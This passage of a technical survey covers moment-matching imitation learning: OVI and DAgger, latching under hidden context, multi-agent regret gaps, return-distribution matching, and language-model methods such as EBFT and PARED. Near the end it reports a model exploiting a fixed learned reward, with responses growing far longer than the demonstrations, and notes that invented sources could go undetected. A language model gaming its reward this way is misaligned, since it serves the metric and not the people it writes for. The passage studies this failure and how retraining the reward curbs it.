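Every "no" is a worst-case result. SPOIL can succeed with only the expert's action values if the expert is optimal and the recordings cover the relevant states well, although Viano and colleagues do not consider such coverage easy to obtain. They also describe a version of OVI in which the expert labels both its own and the learner's trajectories. This version works if the class satisfies either OVI's assumption or SPOIL's, and the user does not have to know which.

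### Experiments with small networks

Viano and colleagues compared OVI with DAgger in a synthetic task where many different policies are optimal. OVI's imitation gap shrank much faster than DAgger's. The total variation distance to the expert's trajectories shrank for DAgger but not at all for OVI, which had learned to match the expert's reward while acting differently. DAgger used its labels to learn which of several equally good actions the expert prefers.

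They also tested four methods on four standard control tasks from the Gymnasium library. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The learners also had two hidden layers, with widths of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Cloning and SPOIL learned from 10 expert trajectories, while DAgger and OVI received 10 rounds of expert labels. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds.

With 64 neurons per layer, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but their performance fell as the networks shrank. OVI had the best results across the range of widths and still performed well with only 2 neurons per layer. SPOIL generally declined faster than OVI, most clearly on balancing a pole on a cart and on swinging up a two-link arm. This pattern fits the theory, since SPOIL must represent the values of many policies. It also suggests that neither DAgger's interactive expert nor SPOIL's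 value function is enough alone.

The evidence for the theory is nevertheless indirect. The experiments used a simplified OVI that learns one policy for all time steps, while the guarantee covers only the layered version. Network width is also an imperfect measure of what a learner can represent. In the exact algorithm, OVI's policy combines the value functions from all K rounds, so it can be more complex than any one of them. A network with 2 neurons per layer is also unlikely to contain the expert's exact value function, and Viano and colleagues leave the effect of errors in the value class to future work.

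## When equal moments are not enough: hidden information, other agents and risk

The guarantees so far assume that the learner observes all the information the expert uses, that no other agent in the environment reacts to the learner's policy, and that only the average total reward matters. When one of these assumptions fails, a learner can match the moments and still do badly. Each failure needs a different remedy.

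### An expert who knows more than the learner

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies an expert with private information. Each episode has a randomly drawn context c, which stays fixed throughout and can affect both rewards and transitions. The expert knows c, but the learner has to infer it from the history h_t of states and actions so far.

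The main example has five buttons, one of which is correct for the whole episode. Pressing the correct button earns a point, but the learner sees only a positive or negative signal after each press, not the points. The signal is wrong with probability ε_obs. The expert knows the correct button and presses it 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it presses one of the other four at random.

There are two ways to infer the context:

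offline: p(c | h_t) ∝ p(c) · Π π_E(a_i | s_i, c) · P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c)

on-policy: p(c | h_t) ∝ p(c) · Π P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c)

The offline formula treats past actions as evidence about c. This is correct for the expert's recordings, because the expert knew c when choosing those actions, but wrong for the learner's own runs, where the first press is a guess. The table shows the probability that button 1 is correct after the learner has pressed it once, when ε_obs is 20 percent.

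| Signal | Offline formula | On-policy formula |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97% | 50% |
| Negative | 69% | 6% |

With the offline formula, a negative signal raises the probability from 20 to 69 percent, so the learner presses the same button again and becomes even more certain. Swamy and colleagues call this the latching effect. The car that kept braking because it had just braked is another example, and practitioners have seen the same effect with steering and acceleration.

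In the offline formula, each press multiplies the odds of that button over any other by 0.9/0.025 = 36. If the button is wrong, the signal usually divides the odds by (1 − ε_obs)/ε_obs. For a learner that always presses the button it thinks most likely, the signals outweigh the presses in the long run only if ε_obs is below about 2.3 percent. If the expert errs 40 percent of the time, the factor is 6 and the threshold rises to about 10 percent, so a less reliable expert makes latching less likely. Swamy and colleagues found similar sharp transitions in simulations of 2,000 steps, where a small change in either error rate could turn an offline learner that matched the expert into one that was right only 20 percent of the time. The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

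### Context-dependent moments

Matching value moments offline has the same weakness. For example, a policy might treat the most frequent button in its history as the correct one. In the expert's recordings, that button is almost always correct after the first few steps, so the policy's choices closely match the expert's. In its own runs, the policy usually sticks with its first guess. A larger moment class would not reveal the problem, because the off-policy payoff does not use the learner's own histories.

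The test functions also have to change. A reward or action value may depend on c, which the learner cannot see, so Swamy and colleagues replace each function f(s, a, c) with an observable one, f̃(h, a). Their guarantees then need two conditions:

- Identifiability: as the episode goes on, the expected difference between f and f̃ goes to zero, whichever policy produced the history.
- Asymptotic realizability: some policy in the learner's class has matching errors that go to zero over time.

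The second condition is weaker than ordinary realizability because it allows early mistakes. The following bounds on the average imitation gap per step hold, up to constant factors, in the limit of long episodes.

| Moments matched | Bound on the average gap per step |
|---|---|
| Reward | The long-run matching error |
| On-policy value | H times the long-run matching error |
| Off-policy value | The sum of the errors at all steps |

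H is the recoverability constant, which is 1 for the buttons because a wrong press loses only one point. Unlike the first two bounds, the third always includes early mistakes. To show that early mistakes can be decisive, Swamy and colleagues return to CLIFF and let the learner go over the edge at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). By step 100 this error rate is below 1 percent, but the learner is still on the road in only 1 of 101 drives. Over 100 steps it loses about 96 points on average.

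The learner does not need an interactive expert. In the button example, reward matching can work with a single test function, which equals 1 when the learner presses the button with the highest share of positive signals so far. This assumes that the signal is right more often than not and that occasional random presses keep testing every button. The function's long-run average is 0.9 for the expert and about 0.2 for a latching learner, so the opponent can easily tell them apart.

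The control experiments are narrower than the theory. A simulated half-cheetah had to run at a hidden target speed, and the learner saw only whether it was above or below the target. A simulated ant found out its target speed after 200 steps. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made cloning worse on average but did not sharply worsen DAgger, which eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it. DAgger had extra expert labels from the learner's own runs, which is the kind of data the theory requires. The experiments did not include reward matching, so they support only the version of the theory with an interactive expert.

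With hidden information, moment matching therefore requires both history-dependent test functions and data from the learner's own runs. Neither helps if the learner's observations reveal nothing about the context, as when the signal is wrong exactly half the time.

### Equal value but different incentives

In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) study a learner that imitates an expert mediator, which recommends actions to several agents as a navigation app does for drivers. If every agent obeys, this is ordinary imitation with one joint policy, and the measure is the value gap, the largest imitation gap for any agent. The earlier bounds still apply, with a gap proportional to εT² for joint cloning and εT for joint reward matching.

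Agents may also ignore the advice. A mediator's regret is the most that any single agent could gain by deviating while the others obey. The regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's. If the expert's regret is zero, no agent can gain by deviating alone, so the expert's recommendations form a correlated equilibrium.

Suppose two drivers share a road network for 100 steps. The mediator tells driver 1 to take the main road, where it earns half a point on each of the last 98 steps. If driver 1 takes a shortcut instead, it meets driver 2 at a junction. The expert would tell driver 2 to go first, and driver 1 would earn nothing. The learner has never seen the junction and happens to tell driver 2 to yield, so driver 1 earns a full point on each of those 98 steps. Driver 2 earns the same in every case.

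| Driver 1's total | Expert mediator | Learner mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 49 | 49 |
| Takes the shortcut | 0 | 98 |
| Regret | 0 | 49 |

When both drivers obey, the expert and the learner produce identical trajectories, so the value gap is zero for every reward, but the regret gap is 49 points. Tang and colleagues' own example has a regret gap of T − 2, which is close to the maximum.

They explain the difference by splitting an agent's gain from a deviation into three parts:

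gain under the learner = (deviator's total under the learner − deviator's total under the expert) + gain under the expert + value gap

For driver 1, this is 49 = 98 + (−49) + 0. Matching the demonstrations controls only the last term. The first term depends on what the mediators would recommend in states that nobody visits when everyone follows the recommendations. This problem disappears with a single agent, because deviating means following another policy. The best alternative is then the same under the learner and the expert, so the regret gap equals the imitation gap.

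No class of test functions on the demonstrated behavior can fix this, because the two distributions are already equal. The learner lacks the expert's advice at the junction.

### MALICE and BLADES

An expert who occasionally visits every state can supply that advice. If each state accounts for at least a fraction β of the expert's steps, Tang and colleagues bound the regret gap of both joint cloning and joint reward matching by a multiple of εuT/β. Here u limits how much one joint action can change an agent's total reward when everyone then follows the expert's advice, except possibly one agent who deviates. They also prove lower bounds of the same order, so running the learner's policy has no general advantage over cloning.

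The factor 1/β can be very large. Suppose the expert sends the drivers to the junction on 1 drive in 1,000. Wrong advice there affects only 1 step in 100,000, so it barely raises the average error. But a driver who deviates reaches the junction on every drive.

MALICE, a multi-agent version of ALICE, weights each recorded state by how much more often a deviation would lead there. In this example the junction has a weight of 1,000. The learner then minimizes the weighted error under the worst deviation by any agent. BLADES, a multi-agent version of DAgger, needs an interactive expert instead of full coverage. It runs the learner's policy with each possible deviation and queries the expert for recommendations in the resulting states.

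Both algorithms have a bound proportional to εuT, without the 1/β. But ε now measures errors in the states that deviators reach, so a small ε is harder to achieve. Both also loop over every deviation. With 10 states and 3 actions, a single agent has 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, deterministic ways to respond to the advice. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

### Searching for deviations

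*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loop by training an explorer. The experts play a Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses independently and none can gain by deviating alone. The exploitability, or Nash gap, of the learned policies is the most that a player could gain by deviating from them.

In the two-player version, player 2 follows the expert while the explorer controls player 1. The explorer earns an artificial reward for reaching situations that the data cover poorly, and the expert's actions for player 2 become training labels. The players then swap roles, and cloning on the labels produces the final policies. The number of expert queries grows as T⁷d⁴/ε² for a Nash gap of ε, where d is the number of features. This guarantee assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the features when the opponent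 plays the expert's policy, and that the features can approximate that policy.

Under the same assumptions, cloning can succeed without queries if the features of unvisited states resemble those of visited ones. The number of demonstrations required grows with the square of a coefficient that measures how poorly the recorded features cover the best deviations. Features that are the same everywhere would minimize this coefficient, but they could not describe the game. On a 3 × 3 grid where two players raced to a goal, cloning fitted its training data perfectly but remained exploitable with two of three feature sets. With the third, which came from a linear neural network, its Nash gap went to zero. The interactive algorithm succeeded with the two feature sets on which cloning failed.

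Viano and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four. On Tic-Tac-Toe, it reduced the Nash gap, but cloning did not. The next table shows the share of Connect Four games that the learned first player won.

| Opponent | Cloning | With exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
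| Solver, noise level 5 | 54% | 97% |

The first player can force a win in Connect Four, so a perfect policy would score 100 percent in every row. Exploration helps a lot, but an opponent that looks for weaknesses still beats or draws with the learned policy in about four out of five games.

### Measuring exploitability from the matching error

*Matching Multiple Experts* studies what can be inferred about a policy's exploitability from its imitation error. Matching the expert's states and actions exactly recovers the equilibrium if the expert visits every state, because the learner's policy must then equal the expert's everywhere. Matching states alone isn't enough, even if the expert visits all of them. In one cooperative game with three states, the expert and the learner visit each state equally often, but the expert gains an average of 2/3 of a point per step while the learner loses one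 point per step.

When matching is approximate, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is PPAD-hard, even if the game is fully known. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

The Nash gap has a useful upper bound when each expert's policy is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. With n players and a cloning error of ε, the gap is at most 2nεT². Here T is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and ε is the average sum of absolute differences in action probabilities for the player with the largest such average. With two players, T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 4 points. It does not apply to the driving example, because driver 1's best route depends on what driver 2 would do at the junction.

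The paper extends the bound to (2nε + δ(ε))T², where δ(ε) limits how far a player's best response can move when the others' policies change by ε. In some games, even a tiny change moves the best response as far as possible, which makes the bound useless. The paper suggests that entropy regularization can help by making best responses change more smoothly.

### Matching the spread of returns

Even with one agent and no hidden information, policies with equal average rewards can carry very different risks. In the first section's lane example, the expert splits every drive evenly between two lanes, while the learner picks one lane by coin toss for the whole drive. If the left lane earns one point per step, the expert scores 50 on every 100-step drive, and the learner scores either 0 or 100.

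Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, therefore match the distribution of total reward, η. Their objective is

min over π: W(η_π, η_π_E)

where W is the Wasserstein-1 distance. This is still an IPM, but its test functions are 1-Lipschitz functions of the total reward instead of functions of one step. If the distance is at most ε, the average totals differ by at most ε. The averages over the worst share α of episodes, a common measure of risk, differ by at most ε/α. For the coin-tossing learner above, the distance is 50.

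A larger moment class fixes this problem, but the policy also needs memory. Suppose an episode has three steps. At step 2, the driver gets 0 or 1 point with equal probability, and both outcomes lead to the same state at step 3, where the driver can take or decline a point. The expert takes it only after getting 0 at step 2, so its total is always 1. A learner that sees only the current state takes the point with some probability p. Its total is 0 with probability (1 − p)/2 and 2 with probability p/2, so its Wasserstein distance from the expert is ½ for every p. With p = ½, it even has the same occupancy measure as the expert. Lazzati and Metelli likewise prove that policies without memory can be at least 0.5 away from the expert with a horizon of only three steps.

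A policy can match the expert's return distribution exactly without using the full history. It needs only the current state, the time step and the reward collected so far. It takes each action as often as the expert does, on average, in that state with that running total. Rounding each reward to a multiple of θ keeps the number of possible totals manageable and adds an error of at most Tθ. With T = 100 and θ = 0.01, the error is at most 1 point, and the policy must distinguish about 10,000 totals.

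### What return matching requires

Both of Lazzati and Metelli's main algorithms assume that the learner knows the expert's reward function, which is a large departure from ordinary imitation. The learner then only needs the demonstrations to learn how the expert handles risk. One of the two algorithms, RS-BC, is behavioral cloning with the running total of reward added to the state. The number of demonstrations it needs for an error of ε grows with the number of states and as T⁶/ε³.

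RS-KT is also given the transition rule. It estimates the expert's return distribution from the demonstrations, then solves a linear program for the policy whose return distribution is closest to that estimate. Total reward is a single number between 0 and T, so N demonstrations estimate its distribution to within about T/√N. RS-KT therefore needs only about T²/ε² demonstrations for an error of ε, however many states there are. Total variation would be a far more demanding objective, and in some problems with three states and 21 steps, a million demonstrations would not be enough.

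In simulations on 50 small random problems, the experts had memory and total reward ranged from 0 to 5. The average Wasserstein distances from the expert were as follows.

| Method | 20 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.011 |
| Cloning | 0.099 | 0.068 |
| Mimic-MD | 0.127 | 0.068 |

Cloning and Mimic-MD stopped improving because their policies had no memory, although an error of 0.068 is small on this scale. When the expert had no memory either, plain cloning was slightly better than both new methods. With 10,000 demonstrations, setting θ to 0.5 instead of 0.05 raised RS-KT's error to 0.106, higher than cloning's.

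If the reward is unknown, the learner must match the return distribution for every possible reward at once. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with a known transition rule, the number of demonstrations needed grows only as |S||A|T³/ε². Their proof assumes an oracle that finds the best policy among all history-dependent policies, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm can do this.

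## Moment matching for training language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Writing is therefore a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. Standard training maximizes the log-probability of each next token in recorded text, which is behavioral cloning with a logarithmic loss. The average loss per token on held-out text is the validation cross-entropy.

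### Text as a decision process

Some earlier difficulties disappear in this setting. The learner knows the transition rule exactly, and the rule is deterministic, so random events in the environment can't mislead the learner as they misled the drone. A program can also start practice from any state by loading a piece of text.

Searching for a policy is no easier, because text has the same structure as the TREE environment, where no two paths lead to the same state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token continuations. Moment matching is practical for text only because the learner starts from a trained model, whose samples already resemble the expert's text.

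Errors over long outputs also remain, because the model is trained to continue recorded text but in use continues its own. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Braverman and others that a model's uncertainty about the next token grows as its output gets longer, even if the model predicts recorded text well. A perfect model would show no such growth. Choosing test functions is also harder than in the highway example, since nobody can list everything that makes a text good.

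### Distillation with action-value moments

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher can serve as an interactive expert, because it can compute its next-token probabilities for any text the student has written. Most methods reduce a divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. Jia (2024), in *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models*, applied the value-moment games of Swamy and colleagues instead. The objective adds the off-policy and on-policy payoffs:

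min over π, max over f and g: E_π_E[ Σ_t ( f(s_t, a_t) − f(s_t, π) ) ] + E_π[ Σ_t ( g(s_t, π_E) − g(s_t, a_t) ) ]

Here π_E is the teacher and π is the student. These are U₂ and U₃ without the scaling and with test functions that act as rewards instead of costs. If the two classes contain the right action values, each maximized term is at least as large as the imitation gap.

Both test functions are language models with the student's architecture and an added linear output layer. Training starts from a student that already imitates reference answers, and then repeats two steps:

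1. The teacher and the student write responses to prompts. The test function f takes a gradient step that raises the first term, and g takes one that raises the second. In most experiments this happens five times.
2. The teacher and the student write new responses, and the student takes one gradient step that lowers the sum.

The student's gradient in the first term credits each possible next token with its own value. The second, on-policy term gives every token in a response the same weight, the total discrepancy for that response, and so loses much of the token-by-token credit that action values could provide.

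Jia proves that if the test functions can take any values between −1 and 1, the payoffs are at most the total variation distance between the next-token probabilities, summed over the steps, and concludes that minimizing total variation may be suboptimal. However, the two quantities are equal for that class, because a test function's sign can be set separately for every text and every next token. Any advantage of moment matching over minimizing total variation must therefore come from the limits of the network that represents the test functions.

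Those limits are hard to assess because a low payoff may mean that the test functions are weak. The test functions learn at a tenth of the student's rate, so their five steps per round add up to only half of the student's total step size. In AdVIL, the test function's learning rate was a hundred times the policy's.

The table gives some of Jia's results, averaged over three random seeds. The first three rows show GPT-4's ratings of answers to instructions, with a student of 2.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 6.7 billion. The other rows use smaller students and a different teacher.

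| Test | Student before distillation | Best earlier method | Moment matching | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly instructions | 46.8 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
| Self-Instruct instructions | 40.8 | 53.4 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| Vicuna instructions | 34.8 | 46.3 | 47.8 | 46.2 |
| Commonsense reasoning, accuracy | 60.7 | 63.6 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| Summarization, overlap with reference | 40.6 | 42.6 | 43.7 | 52.5 |

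Moment matching came first on every test, but its lead on the first two rows is smaller than the reported spread between runs. In a separate comparison under a common setup, it also beat forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and total variation on both the teacher's text and the student's. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. As Jia acknowledges, the extra networks use more memory and the extra steps take more time, and the results do not show what the other methods would achieve with the same computation. The tests used models from the GPT-2, T5 and OpenLLaMA families, so the results compare moment matching with the methods of 2024 and are not a current ranking.

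### Matching the features of short continuations

Jelassi and colleagues match reward moments with a closed-form opponent, so they need no teacher and no adversarial network. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), compares the average features of the model's continuations with those of the recorded text. For a context c, a continuation y and a feature vector φ(c, y), the feature-matching loss is

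L_FM = E_c[ ‖ E_model[φ(c, ŷ)] − E_data[φ(c, y)] ‖² ]

L_FM is Abbeel and Ng's feature gap, squared and calculated separately for each context. If the reward is w_c · φ(c, y), where the weights w_c can differ between contexts but have length at most 1, then the average imitation gap over a continuation is at most √L_FM by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

A context usually occurs only once in the data, so the second average is unknown. The conditional feature-matching loss replaces it with the features of the one recorded continuation:

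L_CFM = E_c,y[ ‖ E_model[φ(c, ŷ)] − φ(c, y) ‖² ] = L_FM + E_c[ Var(φ(c, y) | c) ]

The variance term doesn't depend on the model, so both losses have the same gradient. For example, suppose people continue a context with "left" 70 percent of the time and "right" otherwise, and each word has its own feature. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a feature-matching loss of 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The variance is 0.42, so the model's conditional loss is 0.50, and a perfect model would still have a conditional loss of 0.42.

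The variance also grows with the length of the continuation. Jelassi and colleagues found that a cloned model's conditional loss rises with length, but even a perfect model's loss would rise, so the increase alone doesn't prove that errors compound.

### When matching features recovers the distribution

A strictly proper scoring rule is a loss that only the true distribution minimizes. The feature-matching loss is strictly proper if the features are rich enough that equal averages imply equal distributions. EBFT takes its features from a frozen copy of the model. It takes the activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of the network's depth, scales each part to length 1, and joins them into a vector of several thousand numbers. Jelassi and colleagues conjecture that these features are nearly rich enough to meet the condition.

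Taken literally, the condition can't hold for so few features. Averaging is linear, so the averages of d features can distinguish all distributions only if there are at most d + 1 outcomes, and a single next token already has tens of thousands. For example, if four continuations have features that point north, east, south and west, a writer who alternates between north and south has the same average as a model that alternates between east and west. Scaling the features to length 1 does rule out the simplest error, in which a model always writes one continuation whose features lie midway between those of two others, like the driver who hits the obstacle.

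The full objective is L_FM + γ · L_CE, where L_CE is the cross-entropy and γ sets its weight. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so any positive γ restores the guarantee in theory. In the experiments, γ was at most 0.1.

### How EBFT trains the model

The model samples several continuations of each context, and a policy-gradient method raises the probability of those with a high reward:

r(ŷ) = 2 φ(c, ŷ) · φ(c, y) − 2 φ(c, ŷ) · E_model[φ(c, ỹ)]

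The first term rewards similarity to the recorded text, and the second penalizes similarity to the model's other samples. Together, the two terms equal twice the kernel witness function for a linear kernel. In the left-right example, the first term alone gives "left" an average reward of 1.4 and "right" 0.6, so the model would learn to always write "left". With the second term, a model that writes "left" 80 percent of the time gets −0.2 for "left" and 0.2 for "right", and both rewards are zero at 70 percent.

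Jelassi and colleagues tested this by reducing the weight of the second term. When they did so without a cross-entropy term in the objective, the validation cross-entropy diverged, whereas it fell steadily with the full reward.

All the reported EBFT runs also use whitening, which rescales the features so that a few directions don't dominate the comparison. EBFT computes this rescaling from only four samples per context, which changes the reward considerably. Under conditions that Jelassi and colleagues say hold in practice, the reward's second term is zero when all four samples have different features, and otherwise depends only on how often a sample repeats. They also normalize the first term, because it otherwise becomes too weak. They acknowledge that the resulting reward does not correspond to minimizing any explicit loss, so the argument about scoring rules supports the practical method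 only indirectly.

During training, the learner in EBFT generates eight-token continuations of recorded text. Like MMDP, EBFT therefore restarts the learner in the expert's states, so errors can still compound in long outputs.

### What EBFT achieved

The main experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model for coding and a 1-billion-parameter model for translation. The baselines were ordinary cloning, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which in coding means rewarding programs that pass all the unit tests. These are the best results for each method after training on programming questions with reference solutions.

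| Method | Validation cross-entropy | Feature loss | Problems solved, one deterministic answer (%) | Problems solved, 16 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4 | 71.5 |
| SFT | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3 | 72.8 |
| RLVR | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5 | 75.2 |
| EBFT | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8 | 77.1 |

EBFT solved slightly more problems than RLVR without running any tests. Its advantage in feature loss also held for continuations much longer than eight tokens, which is some evidence against the worry about compounding errors. On raw code without questions or tests, where RLVR can't be used, EBFT solved 54.8 percent of problems and SFT solved 50.4 percent. In translation, EBFT beat SFT on the main quality score, 0.725 to 0.717. RLVR that started from an SFT model did better on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, but BLEU was also its training reward.

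Surprisingly, EBFT reached a lower cross-entropy than SFT, even though SFT minimizes cross-entropy directly. This happened on the programming questions even with γ = 0. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that whitened matching approximates the KL divergence when the model is already close to the data. I would want to see a stronger SFT baseline before relying on this explanation. All methods trained for two passes over the data, but EBFT does more computation per pass. In translation, the SFT model used as a starting point for other methods had a higher validation cross-entropy after one pass (2.647) than the original model (1.870), which suggests that its settings were poor for this measure.

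The ablations also make it less clear that semantic features matter. The two most harmful changes were removing the whitening and averaging features over all tokens instead of using the last token's. Giving the feature network random weights hurt performance only modestly, and using a 7-billion-parameter feature network gave no clear improvement. EBFT improved coding models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters by similar amounts.

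### Matching whole responses with named features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) treats an entire response as a single action. Its method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the proportions of five topics, and the length. Another language model assigns the two scores, and a standard topic model supplies the proportions.

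A logistic regression then learns to distinguish demonstrations from the learner's responses. Its 44 inputs are the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products. If D is the estimated probability that a response is a demonstration, the learner's reward is log D. A penalty keeps the learner close to its starting model, and the regression retrains on recent responses as the learner changes. This is GAIL's training loop with a much smaller class of test functions. Wiliński and colleagues show that the regression can do no better than chance exactly when each input has the same average over the demonstrations as over the learner's responses, so the game matches 44 moments.

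The averages are taken over all prompts, whereas EBFT compares averages for each context. Suppose simple and complex questions are equally common, and an expert writes 200 tokens for simple ones and 800 for complex ones, while a learner does the reverse. Both have the same average length and average squared length, so the regression can detect the swap only through another feature, such as helpfulness.

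The demonstrations came from other language models, despite the paper's title. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. A different language model compared each trained model's responses with the same model's responses before training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training | Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Gemma, 4 billion parameters |
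|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1 | 51.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| SFT, then direct reward | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8 | 61.8 |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to saved responses from the Qwen model. The direct-reward method maximizes the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. PARED improved both SFT models, but on Gemma the direct-reward method did much better, so learning how the demonstrations combine the features doesn't always beat maximizing the average of two of them. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED on the original Qwen model had a win rate of 64.6 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for SFT. The published confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs or between judges.

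### High rewards without a better match

Wiliński and colleagues also used the squared maximum mean discrepancy to measure whether the features moved closer to those of the demonstrations. Starting from the original Qwen model, PARED reduced this distance from 0.065 to 0.020. Starting from the SFT model, which was already close, PARED increased it from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The distance also rose in the other two experiments that started from SFT. Better moment matching therefore doesn't explain the higher win rates after SFT. Instead, the learned reward may push useful qualities beyond their level in the demonstrations, leading the judge to pick those responses more often.

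The same mechanism can do harm. In one experiment, the regression learned before training that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations, and then stayed fixed. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the regression ranked a random demonstration above a random response only 8 percent of the time. This is the overshoot expected when a learner fully maximizes a fixed witness function. Retraining the regression held the average to 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1 to 85.8 percent. With length removed from the features, the fixed and retrained versions performed about equally well, with win rates of 83.7 and 84.6 percent.

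Retraining can't help with a property that none of the features capture. If a learner invents a source and the scoring model doesn't detect it, all eight features, and therefore the reward, can stay the same. EBFT is harder to exploit in this way because it uses thousands of features, but nobody knows which errors leave their averages unchanged. PARED's reward is easier to inspect, which is how Wiliński and colleagues found the problem with length.

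The three methods differ in what they compare and in what they need from the expert.

| | Adversarial distillation | EBFT | PARED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moments | Action values of each token | Average features of a continuation, for each context | 44 averages over whole responses, pooled over prompts |
| Source of the test functions | Two trained networks | Frozen copy of the model | Eight chosen features and a logistic regression |
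| Learner's own samples | Whole responses | Eight tokens after recorded text | Whole responses |
| Access to the expert | Responses and next-token probabilities | Recorded text | Recorded responses |

None of the three papers tests the other two methods. Their starting models, data and measures of quality also differ, so the results can't show whether learned action values, internal activations or named features make the best moment class. A direct comparison would use the same starting model, demonstrations and amount of computation for all three methods. Adversarial distillation also uses the teacher's next-token probabilities, so it would need a separate baseline that has access to them too.
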